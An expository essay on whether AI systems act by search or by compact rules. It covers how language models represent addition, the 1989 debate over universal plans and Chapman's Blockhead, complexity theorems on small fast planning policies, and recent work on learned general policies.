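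Later experiments suggest that models differ in how much they rely on periodic features for addition. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) changes only these features to test whether this makes the model output a chosen number. It does in 52% of attempts with Llama 3.1-8B, but in only about 5% with Gemma 4-12B, which is close to chance, although periodic patterns are visible in both models. So finding a circle or a helix inside a model doesn't show that the model relies on it.

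*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that, in models trained on addition from scratch, how the model splits numbers into tokens determines whether periodic features appear. If a sum takes several tokens, each token is a sum modulo 1,000, and the model learns circular representations. This is addition in base 1,000, much like Levesque's Book D. If the whole sum fits in one token, several methods work, and the representation the model learns depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its parameters.

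Anthropic's researchers found something closer to Levesque's table of digit sums. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. A blog review of the paper describes "lookup table" features that the model uses in addition. One becomes active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and favours answers ending in 5. This stored fact applies to 36 + 59 as well as to 416 + 229, so it covers far more sums than a row in a full table.

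Models can also reuse addition in other tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama handles concepts that repeat in a cycle, such as the months of the year. Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for these concepts instead of a separate clock-like method for each cycle. The researchers identified periodic features using only addition problems, and by changing those features they could also steer Llama's answers to the cyclic questions.

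### Longer numbers

Column addition works for numbers of any length, but a network that has learned to add may not have learned such a general rule. *Rational Transductors* (2026) trains a two-layer transformer on numbers with 10 to 40 digits. It does well within that range, but its accuracy drops to 0% as soon as the numbers exceed 40 digits. The difficulty is the carry. Two digits that add up to more than 9 always produce a carry, and two that add up to less than 9 never do, but two that add up to exactly 9 pass on whatever carry arrives from the right. In 999,999 + 1, a single carry has to travel the full length of the number. The paper's own design, a transformer with an extra component that tracks states such as the carry, learns the exact procedure.

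Other redesigned networks have had partial success. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* reports that the best of several such networks scored 64.5% on a binary addition test of how well they handle longer inputs. These are small networks trained for one task, so their scores don't measure what large language models can do. But they show that a network can do more than memorise individual sums and still lack the general competence Levesque had in mind.

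All the networks that answer with a number score the possible answers and pick the one with the highest score. A score measures only how well an answer fits features of the two numbers, so a network can add 36 and 59 without predicting what would happen if it said 94 instead of 95. Once the numbers are long enough, any system that adds them reliably has to compute the total, but neither column addition nor any of the methods found inside these networks does so by comparing outcomes.

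## Stacking blocks: the 1989 dispute over universal plans

Most planning programs of the 1980s worked out a complete sequence of actions before a robot moved. If something unexpected happened partway through, the rest of the sequence could become useless. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed plans that fix a reaction in advance for every state that might arise. He called these *universal plans*.

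His example involved toy blocks and a baby. A later patent of his, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, sets out the rules. A robot arm has to build a tower with block A on B and B on C. A baby at the same table knocks down towers, snatches blocks from the robot's hand and throws them at the robot. The robot may not snatch blocks back, touch the baby or keep anything out of the baby's reach. A fixed sequence of moves won't work, because the baby can undo any of them.

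The universal plan for this task is a tree of goals. To get A onto B, the arm lowers A, which requires that nothing is on B, that the hand is holding A, and that the hand is over B. Each requirement is a smaller goal with its own action and requirements. At every step the robot reads its sensors, follows the tree down to an unmet goal that it can act on at once, and carries out the action. If the baby takes A, the robot detects this at the next reading and returns to the branch for picking A up. A few extra rules put the goals in order, such as putting B onto C before A goes onto B, because the hand can't lift B with A on top.

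A planning program builds this tree from a description of what each action does, so nobody has to write it by hand. In his doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, Schoppers (1989) says that the planner solves search problems for the part of the system that acts, by giving it new rules. This is a form of amortised search.

### Ginsberg's count

Matthew Ginsberg of Stanford attacked the idea of universal plans in *AI Magazine* in 1989. In his article, *Universal Planning*, he defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. "Think about it and then decide" does not count as such an action. He argued that the descriptions of most such functions would be far too large to build.

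He treated the plan as a circuit that receives n binary sensor readings and has a outputs, each of which switches one action on or off. Between the inputs and outputs, it has g *gates*, small components that each turn two binary signals into one. The proof compares the number of plans with the number of circuits.

1. The n sensors have 2^n possible combinations of readings. For each combination, the plan can switch any of the a actions on or off, which gives 2^a choices. There are therefore (2^a)^(2^n) different plans.
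2. A gate can receive four different pairs of inputs and can output 0 or 1 for each pair, so there are 2^4 = 16 types of gate. Choosing a type for each of g gates gives 16^g possibilities.
3. Each gate needs two incoming signals and each action needs one, which makes 2g + a connections. Each connection can come from any of the g gates or n sensors, so there are (g + n)^(2g + a) ways to wire the circuit.
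4. There are therefore at most 16^g (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits with g gates. Some of them carry out the same plan, so the number of plans they cover may be smaller still.
5. Each circuit carries out only one plan. When the plans greatly outnumber the circuits of a given size, most plans need a larger circuit.

Suppose a = 1, so the circuit only decides whether to act. Taking logarithms to base 2, the two numbers are equal when

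2^n = 4g + (2g + 1) log₂(g + n).

Ten sensors require 63 gates, and 20 require about 31,000. Thirty require about 20 million, which a modern chip can easily hold, but 100 require about 7 × 10^27, roughly the number of atoms in a human body.

Circuits well below the threshold can carry out almost none of the possible plans. For 30 sensors, circuits with 10 million gates can carry out at most one plan in 2^568,000,000. Allowing small errors in the actions, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, doesn't help much. Ginsberg pointed out that even if all the actions count as one, the circuit still has to determine when to act, and the calculation above already covers that case.

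Ginsberg gave the number of gates as "on the order of 2^n". Solving the equation gives a number closer to 2^n/2n, which hardly affects his argument. In 1949, Claude Shannon had proved a similar result for circuits made of switches. He showed that nearly all functions of n binary inputs need at least about 2^n/n switches, and that no function needs more than a fixed multiple of this number.

Both proofs are sound, but they are about plans picked at random from all possible plans, and neither identifies a specific plan that needs a large circuit. Ginsberg accepted that a particular plan might need far fewer gates than average. He objected that Schoppers had assumed, without defending it, that this was true of plans for the problems robots actually face.

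### The fruitcake problem

Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". He noted that nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements and thought it impractical to specify an action for each.

Nine blocks can be arranged in towers in about 4.6 million ways. A table with one move for each arrangement would take about 4 megabytes, so nine blocks are not too many for a table. But the number of arrangements grows very quickly, and 18 blocks have more than 6 × 10^15.

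Nils Nilsson, another planning researcher, had written a universal plan for this task by adding two special sensors. One measured how much of the word was already in place, and the other identified which block to move first to uncover any given block. Ginsberg was not surprised that the plan was then easy to write. By the same method, a designer could add a sensor that reads "take action 1 now", and the rest of the plan would be trivial because the sensor would already determine the action.

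This is a fair objection. A system's size includes everything between the raw input and the action, even any processing inside the sensors. Nilsson's sensors were also useful for only one task, so they contained much of its solution.

### Blockhead

David Chapman, then a graduate student at MIT, had written Pengi with Phil Agre. Pengi is a program that plays a video game about a penguin, and Ginsberg classed it as an approximate universal plan, one that always produces an action but sometimes a poor one. Chapman replied in the same issue with *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), which presents a program that solves the fruitcake problem. He called the program Blockhead. Philosophers use the same nickname for Block's conversation machine, but Chapman's program stores no table of situations.

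Blockhead consists of a visual system and a circuit with 152 gates. The circuit can access the scene only through a handful of *visual markers*, movable pointers to places in the image. For each marker, the visual system reports whether it is on a block, on the table or in empty space, and which letter the block has. It also reports whether two markers are in the same place. The circuit can move one marker to another, move a marker a fixed distance, make it jump to the next object in some direction, or have the visual system find something, such as a block with a K on it.

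Chapman made the task slightly more general by having Blockhead copy whichever stack is furthest to the right. The program uses five markers, named here for what they do: *model*, *target*, *top*, *table* and *copy*. The table marker stays on the table, and the copy marker starts there.

1. Put the model marker on any block. Walk it down one block at a time until it reaches the table, then back up one. Make it jump to the right until there is nothing further to jump to. It is now on the bottom block of the stack to be copied.
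2. Read the letter on that block, find another block with the same letter, and put the target marker on it.
3. Send the top marker to the target marker and walk it up until it is in empty space, then down one. It is now on the highest block of that heap.
4. If the top and target markers are in the same place, nothing is covering the target block. Otherwise, move the highest block to the table and repeat step 3.
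5. Put the target block where the copy marker is, and move the copy marker onto it.
6. Walk the model marker up one block. If it is in empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Suppose the E at the bottom of the copy is already in place, the next letter is K, and Blockhead finds a K under an R, with a C on top of the R. The top marker moves up to the C, and Blockhead puts the C on the table. The marker then moves up to the R, and Blockhead puts that on the table too. On the third check, the top and target markers are both on the K, so Blockhead puts the K on the E. The letters C and R made no difference to any of these moves.

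Chapman demonstrated Blockhead on 45 blocks, which by his count have 45!, or about 10^56, configurations. He claimed that it acts correctly in all of them. Nobody could test that many, so the claim depends on how the routine works. However high a heap is, repeatedly removing its top block eventually uncovers the target.

Blockhead never works out what the table would look like after a move, and it doesn't compare possible moves. When the top marker climbs a heap, it is locating a block that is already there. The run time is modest because each block moves at most twice, once out of the way and once into the copy.

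Blockhead wastes moves, though. If the E it chooses already has the right K on top, Blockhead takes the K off and later puts it back. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* proves that finding some plan for stacking blocks is easy but finding the shortest, with no wasted moves, is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Ginsberg's objection to helpful sensors is weaker here than it was against Nilsson. Blockhead's markers could serve many other tasks, such as taking a tower apart or sorting blocks into heaps, and none of them reports which move to make next. Chapman also cited evidence that human vision has similar basic operations, except for reading letters, and said that colours could replace the letters.

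Still, the 152 gates don't include the visual system. Chapman admitted that its internals were unrealistic, because it took the blocks' positions directly from the program's data instead of from an image. A system that had to separate real blocks from their background would need vastly more than 152 gates. But even if the visual system had to check every block each time it looked for a letter, the work would grow in proportion to the number of blocks, not the number of arrangements.

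### Structure and state

Chapman's main reply was that Ginsberg had proved a fact about arbitrary functions, and useful tasks aren't arbitrary. The same proof would imply that vision is impossible, since an image has far more pixels than Ginsberg's robot has sensors. It would also rule out business data processing, where the inputs are records instead of pixels.

Even for a tiny image of 10 × 10 black and white pixels, which has 100 binary inputs, most yes-or-no questions need about 7 × 10^27 gates to answer. But checking whether the number of black pixels is odd takes 99 gates, each combining a new pixel with the running result.

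This example also weakens one of Ginsberg's reasons for pessimism, because it shows that a short rule can be sensitive to every input. He argued that the right action can depend sensitively on many sensor readings, and that neighbouring chess positions may call for very different moves, so he saw no reason to expect a compact plan. But changing any single pixel changes whether the number of black pixels is odd, and a tiny circuit can still compute the answer.

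Structure also reduces the number of possible states. Ginsberg assumed that the sensors are independent, so that every combination of readings can occur. For nine blocks, a robot might have a sensor for every statement of the form "X is on Y", "X is on the table" and "nothing is on X". These 90 sensors have about 10^27 combinations of readings, but only 4.6 million can occur, one for each possible arrangement of the blocks. The rest are impossible, such as A being on B while B is on A.

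Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, later rejected what he called the "Shannon/Ginsberg" estimate for this reason. He calculated that a plan covering w possible states should average about w/log w in size. This is still enormous for stacking blocks, where he took w to be roughly N^N for N blocks. Yet the universal plans his method produced grew only as N³, so doubling the number of blocks makes the plan about eight times as large.

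Schoppers traced the difference to variables. A rule such as "to clear X, remove whatever block Y is on it" applies to every pair of blocks, while a circuit without variables needs separate parts for A on B, A on C, and so on. He estimated that variables reduce the expected size from w/log w to (w/log w)^k, where

k = 1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v).

Here p is the number of preconditions an action has, v is how many of them introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects each variable could stand for. Comparing two trees of the same depth helps explain the exponent k. With variables, each action has p branches, but without them, each precondition that introduces a variable needs b branches instead of one. If an action has three preconditions, one of which introduces a variable with ten possible values, k is about 0.44. Using variables then reduces a plan with a trillion parts to one with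 about 200,000.

Chapman's other reply concerned *state*, meaning what a system remembers from one moment to the next. Ginsberg's universal plan depends only on the current sensor readings, but Blockhead's next step also depends on where it has left its markers. Chapman cited John Tsotsos's result that a vision system with no memory and no restrictions on its input would need exponentially many components, while a small amount of memory can reduce this to a number proportional to the number of pixels.

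Memory alone doesn't get around the counting argument, however. It lets a circuit reuse its gates, as Blockhead does each time it looks for a letter. But there are still only so many ways to wire g gates and a small memory, so most arbitrary plans remain out of reach. Reusing gates helps only when the problem has a kind of structure that lets the same steps work repeatedly.

Ginsberg realised that his proof also applies to planners. A computer running a planning program is a collection of gates, so no planner of reasonable size could carry out most universal plans either. He still expected planners to work, because people solve such problems by "figuring out what to do" and a program might imitate them. He added that this approach would fail if the world had no "rhyme or reason". Chapman quoted the remark back at him, because short rules exploit that kind of regularity.

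This concession means the count can't be a reason to prefer planners to rules, because a small planner that always succeeds is itself a short description of the plan it carries out. But a planner may take much longer than a rule to reach its answer, and later theorems show that some planning problems almost certainly have no universal plan that is both small and fast.

### Stored reactions as a cache

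Schoppers answered the original attack on different grounds from Chapman's. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes a universal plan as a *cache*, a store of results kept so that a system doesn't have to work them out again. The cache takes up space but reduces the average time needed to choose a response. Schoppers argued that Ginsberg favoured one extreme of this trade-off, using as little space as possible no matter how much time it took. He found both extremes undesirable but defended using more space.

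The trade is attractive when the same situations keep coming up and delays are harmful. A robot that has to plan afresh whenever the baby touches a block may never finish a tower. But a cache can cover only some situations, while Schoppers originally proposed a reaction for every one.

*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) begins by distinguishing two kinds of reactive plan. *Pure* reactive plans specify an action for every situation, while *caching* ones cover some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thought that he, Chapman and Schoppers all accepted the distinction, even though Chapman would object to the word "plan".

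Ginsberg's first article had objected to the claim that an agent could prepare for everything, not to preparing for every reasonably likely event, or even for "the vaguely likely ones". But he doubted that caching would solve the main problem. Schoppers had shown that storing reactions in a decision tree could cut the time needed to find the right one by about 30%. Ginsberg thought that most of the effort would go into situations with no stored reaction, where the agent has to work out what to do.

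A system that combines the two approaches also has to recognise those situations. Nilsson had suggested that a universal plan could include calling a planner as one of its actions. Ginsberg replied that the plan would then have to label the cases in which to do so. If the plan is a table, missing rows mark those cases automatically. A general rule, however, returns an action for every input, even when that action is wrong.

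Chapman doubted that such combinations would work, because he thought they would be as slow as planning and as short-sighted as reactive systems. He agreed that many tasks require plans, but wanted researchers to study how people use them. A person following a plan fills in most of the details, so the plan only has to cover the points where the right action isn't obvious.

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), the planning researchers Jonsson and Backstrom praised the ingenuity of both Ginsberg and Schoppers but found that their papers had not settled the question with formal rigour.

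### The baby who keeps moving the blocks

Blockhead solves the fruitcake problem, but Ginsberg had another example that it doesn't address. Suppose he wants to put one of Schoppers's blocks on top of another in a particular place. He sets down the first block and goes to get the second. Meanwhile, the baby moves the first one. He puts the second block down, returns the first to its place and goes back for the second, and the baby moves the first block again.

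A universal plan that depends only on the current positions of the blocks would repeat this as long as the baby did. Ginsberg expected that he himself would soon try something else, perhaps carrying both blocks at once, taking the second block to the spot first, or locking the baby in the bathroom. His choice might depend on whose baby it was, because he could discipline his own more effectively than someone else's.

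In Schoppers's version, most forms of interference with the baby are forbidden, so the robot has fewer options. Under those rules, it is reasonable to keep rebuilding until the baby loses interest. Ginsberg had changed the problem by allowing solutions that involve parts of the world outside the original description. His version has unfamiliar parts, whereas a new arrangement of 45 blocks only combines familiar parts in a way not seen before.

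A designer who foresaw this trick could add a rule for carrying both blocks after the baby has moved the same one three times, but the rule would deal only with that trick. Chapman conceded that Pengi is "blind in the face of certain sorts of novel situations", handles only one domain, and doesn't improve with practice. He regarded these as faults of the program rather than of his approach, and hoped that systems able to learn new skills from practice would overcome all three.

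A planner that searches over consequences can produce the plan of locking the baby in the bathroom only if it has some representation of the bathroom, the door and what babies can't open. With that knowledge, it could combine these facts into a plan that nobody had written down as a rule. A planner that represented only blocks, a table and a hand could predict the result of every move it represented and still keep fetching the same block.

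## Planning problems with no small, fast rule

Ginsberg's count shows that most plans need enormous circuits, but it doesn't identify a specific plan that does. Nobody has proved that any natural planning problem needs an enormous circuit. Computer scientists can prove the weaker result that, for some simple planning problems, a small and fast policy would disprove a widely held belief about which questions are harder than others.

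### NP and advice

A procedure runs in *polynomial* time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³. It runs in *exponential* time if the number of steps grows like 2^n. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30. In this section, a rule is "fast" if it runs in polynomial time and "small" if its size is polynomial in n.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast procedure can check a proof of any "yes". One example is 3SAT, a logic puzzle that gives n true-or-false variables and a list of three-part clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but there are 2^n choices. 3SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, since a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe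 no such method exists.

That belief alone doesn't rule out a good policy. A method for 3SAT has to work for puzzles of every size, while a policy may be built for puzzles with exactly 100 variables, and its designers may have spent centuries preparing it. The class *P/poly* allows for both. A procedure in P/poly runs in polynomial time and receives, along with its input, polynomial-length *advice* that is the same for all inputs of a given size. Finding the advice can take any amount of work, and it may even be impossible for any program to compute.

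Advice can therefore represent any small result of an amortised search, such as a list of rules, a table of important cases or the parameters of a trained network. P/poly can be defined equivalently using Ginsberg's circuits, as the set of questions that circuits can answer when the number of gates grows polynomially with the number of inputs.

Advice is very unlikely to make 3SAT easy, because of a theorem that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published in 1982. The theorem concerns the *polynomial hierarchy*, which sorts questions into levels of increasing complexity. Questions in NP have the form "is there an x that passes this test?" One level up, they have the form "is there an x such that every y passes this test?" For example, is there a smaller circuit that gives the same output as this one for every input? Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every". Most researchers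 believe that every level contains questions that are not in any lower level.

Karp and Lipton proved that if P/poly contains all of NP, the hierarchy collapses to its second level. The main step reverses the order of "for every" and "there is". If small circuits could solve NP problems, one of them could find a fitting y for each x, so the question "for every x, is there a y that fits it?" would become "is there a circuit such that, for every x, the y it produces fits?" Repeating this step shortens any longer chain of these phrases to two levels. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, cite a later proof that the collapse would go further.

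### A logic puzzle as a planning problem

In their 1996 paper, Jonsson and Backstrom turned 3SAT into a planning problem. Their version amounts to a panel of lights. Each variable has two lights, one for "true" and one for "false". Each possible clause has one light. A clause has three places, and each place can hold any of the n variables or its negation, so there are (2n)³ = 8n³ possible clauses. The panel has 8n³ + 2n lights in all, and there are three kinds of action:

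1. If both of a variable's lights are off, switch one of them on.
2. If a variable's "true" light is on, switch on the light of any clause that contains the variable.
3. If a variable's "false" light is on, switch on the light of any clause that contains its negation.

The goal is to have every clause light on. To represent a particular puzzle, the panel starts with the lights on for the clauses that the puzzle doesn't contain. The remaining clause lights can all come on only if some choice of values makes every clause in the puzzle true. No action switches a light off, so no plan takes more than 8n³ + 2n steps.

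With three variables, the panel has 216 clause lights and six variable lights. Suppose the puzzle's clauses are "A or B or C", "not A or not B or C" and "not A or B or not C". Making A true, B false and C false allows all three clause lights to be turned on, which takes six steps in total. If C is made true instead, the third clause's light stays off, and no action can reverse the mistake.

All puzzles with n variables use the same panel, actions and goal, and differ only in which lights are on at the start. One policy for the panel would therefore have to solve all of them. Jonsson and Backstrom require only that the policy choose possible actions, report success exactly when it has reached the goal, and reach the goal whenever it can be reached from the starting state. The policy may take detours, and it need not recognise when the goal is unreachable.

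Their proof then takes four steps.

1. Suppose that, for every n, the panel has a small policy that chooses each action quickly.
2. To solve a puzzle, set the starting lights and follow the policy until it reports success or gives up. This takes at most 8n³ + 2n actions, so the whole process is fast. It ends in success exactly when the puzzle has a solution.
3. The policy depends only on n, so it counts as advice. That puts 3SAT in P/poly, and every other problem in NP with it.
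4. By Karp and Lipton's theorem, the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

So no such family of policies exists unless the hierarchy collapses. Every plan is short and every action has at most two preconditions, so the difficulty doesn't come from long plans or complicated actions. Jonsson and Backstrom point out that variables of the kind Schoppers used to shrink his plans don't help. A small memory like Blockhead's doesn't help either, because the process in step 2 could keep track of the memory and still be fast.

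### Giving up size or speed

Jonsson and Backstrom also prove that, for every planning problem of this type, a policy can meet either limit on its own.

Without the limit on size, the policy can be a table arranged as a tree. It checks one light at a time and follows the branch for "on" or "off". Each path ends with the first action of a shortest plan from that state, or a note that no plan exists. Choosing an action takes only one check per light, but the tree for three variables has 2^222, or about 7 × 10^66, paths.

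Without the limit on time, the policy can be a planner. At each step it finds a shortest plan, carries out the first action and discards the rest. The program's size doesn't depend on the problem. It also needs only modest memory, even when the plan is exponentially long, because it can generate the plan one action at a time without storing it. But choosing a single action may take exponential time.

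The planner has to find shortest plans, because the policy replans after each action and can otherwise repeat the same actions without reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is to switch on light P, and there is also an irrelevant light Q. When Q is on, the planner's plan is to switch Q off and then P on. When Q is off, its plan is to switch Q on and then P on. Either plan would work if carried out in full, but the policy carries out only the first action before replanning, so it switches Q on and off forever.

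### What the theorem implies for search

The planner solves every case and no small, fast set of rules does, but this is only because the planner has unlimited time. The theorem therefore doesn't show that hard problems require search. If the planner could examine only n⁵ possible futures before acting, it would itself be a small, fast policy, because its program would still be small and it would now choose quickly. Unless the hierarchy collapses, it would then fail on some panels that have a solution. Jonsson and Backstrom stress that their result covers any mechanism of polynomial size that runs in polynomial time.

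Solving hard problems of this kind therefore requires either a great deal of time or a method that sometimes fails. A system that solves large ones within minutes isn't running the exhaustive planner, so its success must depend on some regularity in the problems it receives. A brief search and a set of rules can both exploit regularities, so the difficulty of these problems is no reason to prefer a brief search.

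Even a solver with unlimited time doesn't have to compare outcomes. The Davis–Putnam procedure, published in 1960, solves logic puzzles by eliminating variables one at a time. From the clauses "A or B or C" and "not A or D or E", it derives "B or C or D or E", which no longer mentions A. If the clauses eventually contradict each other, the puzzle has no solution. Otherwise, the procedure works backwards to find a value for each variable. It never tries a set of values, but the number of clauses can grow exponentially.

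The theorem is also about the worst case. It implies that any small, fast policy fails on some solvable panels, but those panels could be very rare. It doesn't apply to panels of one fixed size, such as 20 variables, because it concerns how a policy's size and running time grow as panels get larger. Jonsson and Backstrom warn against reading their result too negatively and expect many interesting classes of problem to have small, fast policies.

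Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström found a way around the theorem for reversible problems, in which a single action can always undo the previous one. The blocks world and the Tower of Hanoi are both reversible if suitably described. Their policy chooses available moves at random until it reaches the goal or a counter runs out. It may give up on a reachable goal, but the designer can make the probability of this as small as desired. The program is tiny and each choice is fast, but the number of moves can be enormous. For a problem described by k yes-or-no facts, their upper bound on the average number of moves is 2^(3k−1), which is about 540 million for ten facts. This method doesn't apply to the panel of lights, where moves are irreversible and no plan is long.

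### Good plans and shortest plans for stacking blocks

In the blocks world, whether a small, fast policy exists depends on how good its plans have to be. One method that always works is to put every block on the table and then rebuild the required stacks from the bottom up. With m blocks, this takes at most 2m moves. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* gives a better method, which leaves a block alone if it and everything below it are already in the right place. It amounts to two rules:

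1. If the top block of a stack can go straight to its final place, move it there.
2. Otherwise, take a misplaced block from the top of a stack and put it on the table.

If q of the m blocks are already in place, each of the others must move at least once, so every plan takes at least m − q moves. Under these rules, no block moves more than twice, once to the table and once to its final place. The plan therefore takes at most 2(m − q) moves, which is at most twice the minimum.

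One of the paper's examples has two stacks, with A on B on C and D on E. The goal is A on E on B, and D on C. Only C is already in place. The two top blocks, A and D, can't go straight to their final places, because D is on E, and A and B are on C. Rule 2 allows either A or D to go to the table first.

- If A goes first, B can then go to the table, D onto C, E onto B, and A onto E. This takes five moves, the fewest possible.
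- If D goes first, A still has to go to the table before anything can reach its final place. The plan takes six moves.

Gupta and Nau, who wrote the paper, call this situation a *deadlock*. Here, A is in D's way and also in its own way, since it must end up above B again after B has moved. Putting A on the table solves both problems, while putting D there solves only one. When many deadlocks overlap, it is hard to choose the blocks that will resolve them all in the fewest moves. Gupta and Nau prove that this is as hard as finding the fewest arrows to delete from a network so that no loops remain, a known NP-hard problem.

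Planning researchers had mostly used blocks to study a different difficulty, in which achieving one goal undoes another. Gupta and Nau show that this interference isn't what makes the problem hard, because simple rules still find a shortest plan when there are no deadlocks. Other puzzles are also harder to solve in the fewest moves than to solve at all. Bylander (1994) cites a proof that finding shortest solutions is also NP-hard for larger versions of the 8-puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a square frame.

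NP-hardness alone does not rule out using lengthy preparation to produce a small, fast policy for shortest plans. Selman (1994), in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, proved that some block-stacking goals have no small, fast policy that always produces a shortest plan, unless P/poly contains NP, which is very unlikely. Jonsson and Backstrom's panel is worse, because a small, fast policy can't always find even a bad plan for it.

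In block stacking, two short rules are enough to produce plans at most twice as long as the shortest, but producing the shortest plans almost certainly requires a policy that is huge or slow. The number of arrangements is the same in both cases. As with the panel, Selman's theorem also applies to planners with a time limit.

### Which problems have small policies

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) examines how large a neural network needs to be to act as a policy. The networks take a list of objects and their relations, such as "A is on B", and use the same parameters for any number of objects. A network's *depth* is its number of layers, and its *breadth* is the largest number of objects it can relate at once.

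The analysis works backwards from the goal. To clear block B when A is on top of it, a robot has to clear A, free its hand and then lift A. While freeing its hand, it must not cover A again. This requires it to preserve one fact that it has already achieved, so the problem has a *regression width* of one. If the width stays the same however many objects there are, a network of fixed breadth is enough. Mao and colleagues sorted six standard planning problems in this way, for goals that consist of a single fact:

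- In Gripper, a robot carries balls between rooms. Both breadth and depth can stay fixed, because the robot can go directly from any room to any other.
- In the blocks world, Logistics, Rover and Elevator, breadth can stay fixed but depth has to grow with the number of objects. A taller stack above the target block, for example, means a longer chain of blocks to clear.
- In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, breadth has to grow too. When several boxes are in the way, no simple rule determines which to move first.

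For the five easier problems, Mao and colleagues prove that the networks exist by describing how to build them. For Sokoban, they conclude only that a network of fixed size probably can't solve the puzzle in general.

They then trained networks on problems with about ten objects and tested them on problems with up to 50. On a simplified version of Logistics, a network with three layers solved every problem with ten cities but only 23% of those with 50. A network whose depth grew with the number of cities solved all of them. In the blocks world, both kinds of network always cleared a chosen block, since moving blocks to the table at random eventually clears it. But with 50 blocks, the fixed-depth network took 15.7 moves on average, while the one with growing depth took 3.5. Here, as with Gupta and Nau's rules, the simpler policy reached the goal inefficiently.

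The network doesn't need extra depth if its input already states which blocks are above which others. A single rule can then find the top block above the target. Ginsberg's objection about helpful sensors applies here again, because some of the computation was done in producing the input.

These networks choose actions in different ways. In one design by Mao and colleagues, each layer performs another round of backward search from the goal, tracking many possible sets of subgoals. In another, the network selects a single rule for the current subgoal and passes one new subgoal to the next layer, without considering alternatives.

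### Planning width

Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner introduced a related measure, *width*, in 2012, together with a search method called *iterated width*. The simplest version, IW(1), explores the states it can reach in one step, then those it can reach in two, and so on. It keeps a state only if some fact is true there for the first time in the search. IW(2) also keeps a state if it contains a new pair of facts, and IW(k) does the same for groups of up to k facts. A problem's width is roughly the smallest k for which IW(k) is sure to find a shortest plan.

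Twenty blocks have more than 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, but only 420 facts of the form "X is on Y", "X is on the table" or "nothing is on X". IW(1) therefore keeps at most about 420 states. This is enough to find a plan for clearing a chosen block, which is a problem of width one. For a fixed k, the number of states IW(k) keeps grows only polynomially with the number of facts.

Many standard planning problems have small width when the goal is a single fact. In *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, Bonet and Geffner (2023) explain this by relating small width to the existence of general policies that reach such goals by a shortest route. Mao and colleagues similarly prove that a problem with regression width k has width at most k + 1.

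Iterated width searches over consequences by predicting where actions lead and choosing a plan that reaches the goal. But it needs little computation only because the problem has a structure that often allows a short rule as well. A system's success on problems of small width is therefore poor evidence of whether it uses search or a rule.

### Learned general policies

A *general policy* solves every problem in a domain, such as block stacking, however many objects there are. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) gives one for clearing a target block. It uses two features of the state: whether the robot is holding a block, and the number n of blocks above the target.

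1. If the hand is empty and n is more than zero, pick up a block so that n falls.
2. If the hand is holding a block, put it down without changing n.

Neither rule increases n, so the robot reaches the target after finitely many moves. If rule 2 let it put the block down anywhere, it could keep returning the same block to the stack forever. Formally, these rules describe how the features should change and leave the choice of action open. A program could apply them by predicting the result of each action, which would be a one-step search. It could also skip the prediction here, because the right action is always to lift the top block above the target or to put a block down elsewhere.

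*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) explains that earlier logical methods for learning such rules needed training problems large enough for the rules to generalise but small enough for a program to solve optimally. Bonet and Geffner's method avoids listing every state. A planner solves some example problems, and an algorithm looks for a few features that explain the planner's moves and guarantee that the resulting policy stops. This is amortised search that produces rules people can read and prove correct.

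Neural networks can learn from larger problems, though their policies are harder to interpret. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026), Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues trained networks on stacking problems with up to 20 blocks and tested them on problems with up to 488. They compared three approaches on 90 problems from each of ten domains in a 2023 planning competition. The first is a network that chooses single actions without lookahead. The second is a network that runs a brief search based on IW(1), then commits to one of the states the search reached. The third is LAMA, a conventional planner, which had an hour for each problem. The table gives the number of problems each approach solved.

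| Domain | Network alone | Network with brief search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world (90) | 76 | 90 | 57 |
| Spanner (90) | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Rovers (90) | 27 | 67 | 78 |
| Sokoban (90) | 14 | 13 | 44 |
| Floortile (90) | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| All ten domains (900) | 519 | 668 | 586 |

The network without lookahead beat the full planner at stacking blocks, even though the largest problems had over 20 times as many blocks as any it had trained on. On the 30 hardest of these problems, the network solved 16 and LAMA solved three. The network still isn't a clear case of a rule, because it scores each action by estimating how many more steps reaching the goal will take. It doesn't generate the state an action would lead to, but its estimate may depend on an internal prediction of that state.

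Adding a brief search helped in most domains, but the network with search had an hour per problem and the network without it had 15 minutes, so the comparison isn't exact. The hardness theorems give no reason to expect this advantage. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute it to the search handling the intermediate steps, which leaves the network with fewer distinctions to learn. In Sokoban, the brief search made almost no difference. LAMA did much better there but still solved none of the 30 hardest problems.

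*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) describes a training cycle in which a search solves one problem, the solution improves the network's estimates, and those estimates guide searches on larger problems.

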